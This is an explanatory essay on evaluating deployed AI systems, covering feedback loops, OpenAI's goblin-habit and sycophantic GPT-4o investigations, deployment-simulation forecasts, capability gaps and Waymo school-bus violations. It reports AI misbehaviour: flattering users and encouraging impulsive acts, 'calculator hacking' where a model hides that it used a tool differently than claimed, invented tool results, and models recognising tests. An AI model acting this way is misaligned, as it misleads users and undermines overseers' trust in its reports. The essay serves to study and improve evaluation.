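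A correct warning looks wrong in the records when people act on it and prevent the predicted outcome. If a tool flags 100 students, 40 of whom would drop out without help, and advisers persuade 20 of the 40 to stay, the records will show 80 false alarms, though only 60 of the warnings were wrong. The recorded number would rise if advisers persuaded more of the 40 to stay.

The college could withhold the extra advice from a random half of the flagged students, much as the emergency department trial of the sepsis model showed warnings for only half the patients. About 20 of the 50 students without advice would drop out, which would reveal the true rate of 40%. Only 10 of them would have left with advice, so about ten more students would drop out because of the trial. A trial is easier to justify when nobody yet knows whether the help works.

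### Feedback loops

If the college retrains its tool on these records, the new version may learn that students like the 20 who stayed are at low risk, and stop flagging them. This is a feedback loop, in which a model's decisions affect the data that developers use to train or evaluate the next version.

A loop can also sustain an error that began by chance. Suppose a tax office audits 100 firms in each of two districts, and 5% of the firms in each district cheat. By luck, the auditors catch six cheats in the first district and four in the second. A model then divides the next 200 audits in proportion to the cheats caught, so the first district gets 120 and the second gets 80. The auditors can expect to catch six and four again, since these are 5% of 120 and 5% of 80. If they do, the totals become 12 and 8, which seems to confirm a difference that does not exist.

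Dividing the catches by the number of audits would remove this illusion, and it takes almost no work if the office has logged every audit. But this doesn't help if the model stops sending auditors to the second district altogether. To prevent that, the office has to reserve some audits for firms chosen at random. Those audits will usually catch fewer cheats than audits of the most suspicious firms.

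*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies models that change the population they make predictions about, in settings where developers see outcomes only for the cases the model accepts. Ideally, repeated retraining would reach a stable model, one that would stay the same if developers retrained it on complete data from its own use. The paper constructs an example in which retraining on the accepted cases alone can produce a model arbitrarily far from the stable one. All the accepted cases in the example have the same feature value and the same outcome, so the new data contain no information about people with other values. The example does not show that such failures are common.

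Language models have a feedback loop of another kind, because developers train them partly on text written by earlier models.

### The goblin investigation

In November 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the investigation that followed. A safety researcher had noticed a few goblins and gremlins in the model's answers and asked the staff who were checking for particular verbal habits to include those words. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

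Staff and users noticed many more mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4's responses. This time OpenAI compared the personality settings users could choose in ChatGPT. The "Nerdy" setting accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins nearly 80 times as often, on average, as other responses.

The instructions for the Nerdy personality told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world, which could explain some of its uses of "goblin". But the word had also become more common from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that something in training was encouraging it. In reinforcement learning, a reward signal scores a model's answers, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers to the same tasks with and without "goblin" or "gremlin".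 In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for answers containing either word.

This did not explain the goblins in other settings, because OpenAI had applied the reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. Staff tracked the words during training and found that mentions without those instructions rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with them. OpenAI's explanation is that the habit transferred to other settings and may then have grown through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. As the model wrote more answers with goblins, some of them became examples for the next model, which could learn the habit from them. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also identified similar habits with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most mentions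 of frogs were relevant.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did even though it never had a Nerdy setting. As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed the model in Codex not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reprints the instruction.

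#### How well the evidence establishes the cause

OpenAI directly measured that the reward favoured creature words, so this claim has the strongest evidence. The reward probably also made those words more common, because reinforcement learning makes rewarded outputs more likely. But OpenAI reports no training run that removed only the reward. Its fix both removed the reward and filtered the data, so if a later model didn't mention goblins, we couldn't tell which change had worked.

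Two other findings are weaker evidence than they look. Mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 fell when OpenAI retired the Nerdy setting, but that setting had produced two thirds of them, so the total would have fallen regardless of what had taught the model the habit. Transfer would produce the matching rise in mentions with and without the Nerdy instructions, but so could another reward or a batch of training text that affected both conditions.

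*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes the kind of test that would help. Two judge models with different preferences scored every answer, and the researchers split the reward into the average of the two scores and a part based on their difference. When they trained a model on the average alone, it still learned the format of the task but no longer picked up the judge's preference. The result held in both settings they tested, although the removed part made up only a few per cent of the variation in the reward.

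Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, ran a controlled test of how a habit of mentioning goblins spreads. They trained small open models to mention goblins under one system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation, then counted how often they did so under other prompts. When the training prompt was the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy instructions, the share of answers mentioning a goblin was 61.9 percentage points higher under that prompt than under the others, so the habit mostly stayed with the prompt used in training.

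Earlier training could change this. The table gives the share of answers that mentioned goblins:

| Goblin training | Under the special prompt | Under other prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With the special prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no added prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With no added prompt, then with the special prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

The jump from 0.4% to 68.0% overstates the spread, because the rate under other prompts had already reached 46.4% before training with the special prompt began. That training then raised the rate under other prompts by about 22 points, but it had almost no effect on that rate when it was the only training. A habit learned under a special prompt therefore seems to spread more easily if the model already shows it to some degree under ordinary prompts. This makes OpenAI's account of reused text more plausible, since reused answers could have introduced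 the habit there. But the experiment used small models trained to imitate example answers, so it can't show what happened in OpenAI's reinforcement learning.

The reward was probably a major cause of the goblins. How much of the spread came from reused text is less certain.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

Ratings might not have exposed the goblins, since OpenAI thought a single goblin in an answer could be charming. In an earlier case, ratings probably helped cause the fault. GPT-4o was the main model in ChatGPT when OpenAI released an update on 24 and 25 April 2025 that made the model much more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI started to withdraw the update on 28 April.

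OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the signal is often useful. But users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes the new reward and the other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

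The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares the results with those of the existing version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the evaluations for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user feedback and later called this the wrong decision.

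The A/B test was poor evidence against this fault because it partly relied on the same kind of ratings as the new reward. A model that has learned to please people who rate answers will get good ratings, whether or not its answers are better. The testers used a different standard, so their doubts deserved more weight than their number suggests. Willison (2025), in a post also called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considers OpenAI's biggest mistake to be trusting automated tests and A/B results over the testers' doubts.

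A vague doubt still doesn't justify cancelling every release, but it can suggest a test. Zhao and colleagues measure sycophancy by having a user propose a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem and counting how often the model agrees. Running a similar test on the old and new versions of GPT-4o would have quantified the testers' impression.

Going back to the previous version restored more balanced answers, which is good evidence that the update caused the fault. The role of the ratings is less certain, because the update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI describes no version trained without the ratings. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account says only that the ratings "likely" amplified the shift.

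### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Both faults reached users before OpenAI understood them. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes deployment simulation, a way to look for such faults earlier. OpenAI takes real conversations with an existing model, removes that model's last reply and has the new model write another. A language-model grader then checks the new replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated audit searches for unfamiliar ones. After release, OpenAI applies the same grader to real conversations and compares the rates of misbehaviour with its forecasts.

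Deployment conversations are more varied than hand-written tests. They are also harder for a model to recognise as tests, which matters because a model that detects a test may behave differently. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour, the model labelled 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests, compared with nearly 100% of the traditional evaluations.

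#### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations with models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour really occurred in 10 of every 100,000 replies, for example, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. Some errors were much larger. These are four of the 20 behaviours that Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies:

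| Behaviour | Forecast | Rate for GPT-5.2, the previous model | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

The simplest alternative to deployment simulation is to assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours but did no better overall (p = 0.66). OpenAI's summary emphasises behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation was closer for 8 of these 11. But a forecast of no change is by definition wrong by at least that factor for all of them, and nobody knows before a release which behaviours they will be.

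The simulation compares well with OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that have caused misbehaviour before. Among the large changes that both methods could forecast, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate of misbehaviour would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, and the existing tests did so in 7. Across all 27 comparisons, including small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the existing tests in 16.

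OpenAI's summary describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as registered in advance. Williams and colleagues explain that they registered one set before the release, then improved the method and registered a second set after the release but before seeing the results. They also corrected mistakes in the comparison figures after seeing the results. The forecasts are still better evidence than those for earlier models, which the researchers made entirely in hindsight.

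#### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The behaviour appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only new kind of misalignment that OpenAI knows of in the ChatGPT conversations it studied. The researchers later simulated that release and found the behaviour in their audit, so OpenAI could have used the method to discover it in advance. However, this is only one success, and the behaviour was fairly common and already known to the researchers.

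The simulation then underestimated the same behaviour in GPT-5.4 by a factor of 21. Most of its largest errors seem to have come from differences between the simulation and ChatGPT, rather than from changes in what users asked. OpenAI expects to reduce them with engineering. In a separate test with coding agents, OpenAI had a language model imitate the tools the agents used. When that model had enough information about the original files and results, another model could hardly tell the simulated work from the real thing.

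#### What the method can't measure

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Developers still need tests that try to provoke very rare but serious failures.

The simulation also stops after one reply, which the user never sees. There is therefore no correction, complaint or outcome, and the grader has to recognise the error without them. OpenAI excluded business customers, conversations with attached files and people who had not allowed it to use their data from the main forecasts, and misbehaviour may be more or less common in these cases. Sycophancy is not one of the 20 behaviours, although two of them cover encouraging delusions and emotional dependence.

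#### Public conversations and outside checks

Researchers outside OpenAI can't replay its private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) therefore tests the method by replaying about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues report that estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent private conversations. Replaying WildChat also elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one. WildChat was much less useful for behaviours associated with tools and long tasks, where Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large as for other behaviours. Most of the WildChat conversations they used were very short.

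In all this work, OpenAI reports on its own models. Outsiders can't check the private data, and an OpenAI model grades both the simulated and the real replies. If the grader can't detect a certain kind of deception, it will miss it in both sets of replies, and the forecast will still look accurate. But the researchers also publish results that count against the method, which makes the favourable ones easier to believe.

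Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. They acknowledge that GPT-5.4 may favour OpenAI's models. The order hardly changed when they repeated the ranking with o3 as the judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could have the same bias. A judge from another company would be a better check.

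## Capability gaps discovered in use

A capability gap is a task that people expected a system to be able to do but that it cannot do, even when its input, instructions and output format are adequate. Users often infer a gap from repeated failures, and sometimes they are right. But a record of failures rarely shows whether the input, instructions and output format were adequate, and at least four other causes can produce the same wrong answers.

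Suppose a company has a language model read invoices and record when each payment is due. The model gets 100 invoices wrong, all of which say "30 days from the end of the month" instead of giving a due date. If this is a capability gap, the model cannot work out the date from such terms. The table lists other possible explanations, with a test for each.

| Other cause | How it could happen here | Test |
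| --- | --- | --- |
| The information never reached the model | The terms are on page two, and the software sends only page one | Paste the terms into the request and run it again |
| The output format or length prevented success | The software accepts only dates that appear on the invoice | Let the model answer in free text |
| The instructions did not elicit the ability | The prompt asks for "the date on the invoice" | Describe the task fully, add a worked example and let the model write out its calculation |
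| The model applied a shortcut | It gives the last date on the page, which is usually the due date | Add an unrelated date at the bottom and see whether the answer changes to it |

Checking the input first makes sense because no instruction will help if page two is missing. The pistol at Antioch High School may also have gone undetected because the input was missing. Several causes can act together, so a model that receives page two may still give the last date it finds.

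If the model succeeds after someone supplies the terms, relaxes the output format or improves the instructions, it already had the ability. The shortcut test is less conclusive, because an answer that follows the added date shows that the model relies on position, but not whether it could have calculated the date. McCoy and colleagues thought that BERT had the grammatical information it needed for HANS but had not learned to use it.

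Continued failure is weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability than success is that it has one, since someone may later find better instructions. Success can also mislead if the tester tries often enough. A model that picks at random among four dates has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts. The tester should therefore count every attempt, and should also check that any worked example doesn't contain the answer.

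### Performance and competence

Psychologists distinguish performance, which is what someone does on a test, from competence, which is the underlying ability the test is meant to measure. A student who has memorised the answers performs better than their competence warrants, and one who misreads the questions performs worse. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, found both kinds of mismatch in the same AI models.

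Researchers tested three models from 2025, OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, on ConceptARC. This is a set of 480 coloured-grid puzzles in the style of ARC, with 30 for each of 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Each model received the puzzles once as text, with a number standing for each colour, and once as images. The researchers also varied whether a model could write and run Python programs. Every answer had to include a grid and a rule in words. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of people who had solved the puzzles as images.

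| Solver | Text | Text, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | Not tested | Not tested | 73.0% | Not tested |

These figures are the share of grids that were correct on one attempt, with the models set to medium reasoning effort. Judged on accuracy alone, o3 would seem better than people at abstract reasoning from text and almost unable to do it from images.

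#### Sorting the rules

The researchers then sorted the stated rules into three classes. An intended rule uses the concept the puzzle's designers had in mind. An unintended rule fits all the worked examples but uses something else. An incorrect rule doesn't fit the examples. When four people independently sorted 192 of the rules, they agreed 84.8% of the time on average (κ = 0.70).

In one puzzle, Claude gave the intended rule, which is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by the arbitrary number that stood for each colour, and remove the first two. This fitted the examples but produced a wrong grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude took the numbers that occurred least often and chose the second smallest, which happened to give the right colour.

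With text and Python, about 27% of the correct grids from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The figure was about 19% for Claude and 7% for people. Accuracy therefore overstated how often the models found the intended abstraction.

The comparison with people is less certain than those percentages suggest. If o3 solved 75.6% of the puzzles and 27% of those solutions used some other rule, it solved at most about 55% of all the puzzles in the intended way. People solved 73%, but the researchers could not classify the rules behind about 19% of those solutions, so people solved somewhere between 54% and 68% of the puzzles in the intended way. People also never saw the puzzles as numbers, and Beger and colleagues accept that people might have used the same shortcuts if they had.

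With images, accuracy instead understated the models' abstract reasoning. o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced a correct grid for only 29.2%. For Gemini the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%, and for Claude 14.4% and 6.9%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, and o3 did much better when it could use Python's image-processing tools. Giving the same puzzles as text also tests whether the input was adequate, and o3 solved most of them in that form. These models had a capability gap, but much of it lay in reading images and building grids. Someone who saw only the 5.6% could easily have attributed it entirely to poor abstract reasoning.

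The rule a model states may not be the one it used. In over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked, the model's grid matched its stated rule. This makes stated rules useful evidence, but a different rule could have produced the same grid. The stated rules also varied between runs. When the researchers ran 48 puzzles three times, each model's rule stayed in the same class in all three runs for only about 55% of the puzzles they could compare.

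Beger and colleagues did not test newer models, so their percentages may not apply to current ones. Reasoning models had exceeded average human accuracy on the original ARC puzzles before this study, but that result is ambiguous in the same way as o3's 77.1%. The researchers also found signs that models had overfitted to the usual number codes in preliminary experiments on the original puzzles and their successor, ARC-AGI-2.

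### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models fail completely once a puzzle is complex enough. They used four puzzles that they could make larger step by step: the Tower of Hanoi, a game of jumping checkers, a river crossing and a block-stacking task. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg. The solver may move only one disk at a time and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten.

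"The Illusion of Thinking" compared reasoning models with standard versions, such as DeepSeek's R1 with its V3. On small puzzles, the standard models did about as well or better while generating less text. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but the accuracy of both fell to zero on large ones. As the puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed, those models also wrote less reasoning, although they had not reached their output limit. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi barely helped. The paper concludes that both kinds of model have the same fundamental limitations.

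*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) replied that the tests had confused reasoning with typing. Its acknowledgements credit Claude Opus with most of the writing, and its human author, Alex Lawsen, later wrote that it had begun as a joke and contained errors. Its main objections still deserve an answer:

- The solver had to list every move, so a large puzzle could need more text than a model can produce.
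- Some river crossings had no solution. With six or more pairs of travellers and a boat for three, nobody can get everyone across under the rules, yet the models' answers counted as failures.
- When asked for a program that prints the moves, models could handle a tower of 15 disks.

The objection about river crossings is correct. The objection about length explains only part of the Tower of Hanoi result. If each move takes ten tokens, thirteen disks need about 82,000 tokens, which is more than the 64,000 that the models could use. But accuracy had already collapsed by about ten disks, which need only about 10,000 tokens, well within that limit. The program appears in many textbooks, so writing it shows that a model knows the procedure but not that it can carry it out.

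A solver's success rate can also fall steeply to zero without any change in how it works, because the puzzle counts as solved only if every move is right. A solver that gets 99% of moves right, each independently of the others, will complete seven disks 28% of the time and ten disks about once in 30,000 attempts. The position of the first mistake would help distinguish this from a change in method. A solver with a constant error rate should be as reliable on its first 50 moves with ten disks as with six, while one that stops following the method on large puzzles should make its first mistake sooner.

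Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, later repeated the river crossing test using only solvable versions, and models solved some with more than 100 pairs. They also let models give the Tower of Hanoi moves a few at a time, so that no single answer was long. The models still failed at around eight disks, so the output limit was not the only cause.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues asked a small model for one move at a time and chose each move by a vote among several answers. The system solved a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. The prompt contained the rule for choosing the next move, so the task tested reliable execution rather than planning.

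The models of 2025 therefore could not reliably carry out a long procedure without outside help. This is a narrower claim than saying they could not reason, and a developer can act on it, for instance by having ordinary software check each move.

### Code that passes its tests

Automated tests can also hide a failure. In open-source software projects, developers propose changes as pull requests (PRs), and maintainers decide whether to merge them. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from such projects, evaluates code by running tests, without review by maintainers. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, had maintainers review code that passed these tests and found that they would not merge many of the changes (*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, 2026).

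Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models and 47 changes by people that the projects had merged years earlier, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the changes by people, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. An acceptance rate of 34%, for example, would become an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the automated tests. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

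The maintainers rejected some changes for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke other code or did not fix the original problem. METR got similar results when it counted every change that a maintainer judged more than 80% ready, so matters of taste at the last step don't explain the whole difference.

METR does not call this a capability limit, because the models had one attempt, while a human developer would normally get comments and revise. If a maintainer rejects code over style, a tester can give the model the maintainer's comments and ask for a new version. If the new version is acceptable, the cause was the instructions. A change that leaves the original problem unfixed is more likely to show a capability gap, but it needs the same test. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and later models may do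 better.

Tests can also reject valid solutions because, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out, developers often write them to check one particular change. METR examined 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found valid code among them for only one problem. That is reassuring for the three projects METR sampled, but the sample is small.

### Retinal screening in Thailand

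Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and a specialist can see the damage in a photograph of the back of the eye. Google had developed a model that detected this damage about as well as specialists on test images. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) describes what happened when nurses in 11 Thai clinics began to use the model.

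In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade. A good photograph requires a wide pupil, and therefore a dark room, but only two of the clinics had a screening room that staff could darken. Slow internet connections also caused delays. The system's policy was to refer patients with rejected images to a specialist, so someone with healthy eyes might have to travel to another hospital.

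From the clinic's point of view, the system couldn't screen one image in five. The first explanation to check is that the photographs lacked the information the model needed. Evaluators can test this by darkening the room, photographing the same patients again and seeing whether the system grades the new images. But nurses thought some of the rejected images were readable. If specialists could grade those images reliably, the information was there, and the system had a gap on photographs of the quality that clinics take. Evaluators therefore have to decide what counts as adequate input before they can call a failure a capability gap.

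The model could grade good photographs from Thai patients. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (2022), a later study at nine Thai clinics, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues found that it detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for retina specialists who read the images.

### Driverless cars and school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and stay stopped until the signals end. Waymo's driverless taxis have repeatedly failed to do this, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation in October 2025. Its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on 22 September. A Waymo car approached the right side of a stopped bus from a side street and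 stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, near the students getting off, and continued down the road past the stop arm.

The stop is some evidence that the car recognised the bus, although a car could also stop simply because something is in its way. If the car had driven by without slowing, we would naturally have guessed that it had not recognised the bus.

Waymo gave its own explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted to NHTSA for the recall. The software was designed to avoid blocking priority vehicles, which include school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how it predicted other road users' behavior. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus would sometimes determine that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the road. On this account, the software had the information it needed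 and could stop for buses, but wrongly prioritized clearing the road over staying stopped.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Mid-September 2025 | The August release is in wide use |
| 5 to 17 November 2025 | Waymo installs an update on all 3,067 affected vehicles |
| 20 November 2025 | Austin's school district has counted 19 violations since the school year began |
| 10 December 2025 | Waymo files the recall, which covers the update it has already installed |
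| Mid-January 2026 | Austin's count reaches 24 |
| 25 March 2026 | Another Waymo car passes a school bus in Austin |
| 9 November 2026 | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the update worked |

Austin's school district complained in a letter of 20 November that five of the 19 violations had happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place (Austin ISD, 2025). These five violations are weak evidence against the update, because Waymo did not finish installing it until 17 November and some of the cars involved may still have had the old software.

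The later violations show that the update had not ended the problem. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports a total of 24 by mid-January, five more than in the letter. At the earlier rate of 1.5 a week, five weeks of school would have brought seven or eight more. Even at that rate, chance alone would give five or fewer about a quarter of the time, so these counts can't show whether the update had reduced the rate. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026) describes the March incident.

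#### The same violation with another cause

At least one of the later violations doesn't fit Waymo's explanation. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a violation in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. It sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

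The immediate cause was a worker's false answer. But the system asked because it had not settled the question itself, even though the red lights were flashing in daylight and clear weather. It may have a capability gap in recognising the signals, or it may have a cautious threshold for asking, in which case the software might have been right without help. Waymo could distinguish the two by replaying the recording without the worker's answer and checking how the software classifies the lights. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* quotes a Waymo statement that the company had collected data with the district on different light patterns and conditions, which suggests Waymo considered recognition worth checking.

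Atlanta's records also raise doubt about Waymo's statement that the behaviour appeared only with the August release. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the city's schools counted nine violations by Waymo cars in a period that started in May 2025. Any of the nine that happened before the release would need a different explanation.

#### The position in November 2026

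NHTSA's new inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. According to the agency, most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the update (Reuters, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Austin's totals up to mid-January suggest the opposite, since 19 of the 24 incidents were already in the letter of 20 November. NHTSA must therefore be counting many later incidents, including incidents from elsewhere, or leaving out some early ones.

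Waymo told Reuters that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026. At Austin's earlier rate, its cars would have committed about 30 violations there in 20 weeks of school, so 20 weeks without any would be strong evidence of improvement. A lack of citations is weaker evidence, because a citation requires a camera or a witness and a decision by the police. The first incident that Waymo traced to the August release did not lead to one. It is also unclear from Waymo's statement whether its software improved or its cars met fewer buses. NHTSA has not yet reported what caused the incidents after the update.

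### Repair as a test of the diagnosis

A diagnosis lets developers predict what a repair will fix. If the invoice model fails because it takes the last date on the page, making it use the payment terms should also work on invoices that nobody has complained about, such as those with 60-day terms or a due date in the following year. A patch fixes only the reported cases, and an extreme example is a list of the 100 failed invoices with their correct dates. The invented figures below show why the reported cases can't distinguish a patch from a true repair.

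| Invoices | Correct before | Correct after a patch | Correct after a true repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The 100 reported failures | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| New invoices with similar terms | 5% | 5% | 97% |
| Invoices with a printed due date | 98% | 98% | 98% |

The last row checks whether the change made the model worse elsewhere. A model that now adds 30 days to every date would get many of the new invoices right but fail on the ordinary ones.

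Someone should write the new variants before the repair and withhold them from the people making the repair. The variants also need to differ in more than surface details. When McCoy and colleagues retrained BERT on pairs like those in HANS, it did perfectly on swapped sentences it had never seen but failed on a set of passive sentences.

The number of variants tested limits how low an error rate the test can establish. If a repaired system gets all 100 new cases right, its true error rate is probably below 3% (with 95% confidence). Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without an error. Suppose Waymo's cars met 1,000 stopped school buses a week in Austin and passed 1.5 of them illegally. Then even the faulty software would have a 74% chance of completing 200 ordinary staged encounters without a violation.

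The diagnosis allows a smaller test because it identifies the conditions that should cause the failure. If Waymo's account is right, the old software should fail much more often when the car seems to be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. Engineers could stage or simulate that situation with different buses, roads and directions of approach, and run both the old and new software in each case. If the old software failed no more often in these cases than elsewhere, the diagnosis would be doubtful, regardless of how the new software performed.

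If a repair changes several things at once, its success doesn't prove that the diagnosis was right. Waymo's November update stopped the software from prioritising a clear road over staying stopped for a school bus, but it also included other improvements to behaviour around school buses. The recall report mentions a successful validation but doesn't include the results. To find out which change mattered, Waymo could test the changes one at a time by replaying the recorded violations in simulation.

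Failures after a repair need the same care because they may have a different cause. The car on 12 January had stopped and was waiting for an answer, so correctly repairing the priority rule would not have prevented that violation. Preventing it would have required better signal recognition or a correct answer from the remote worker.
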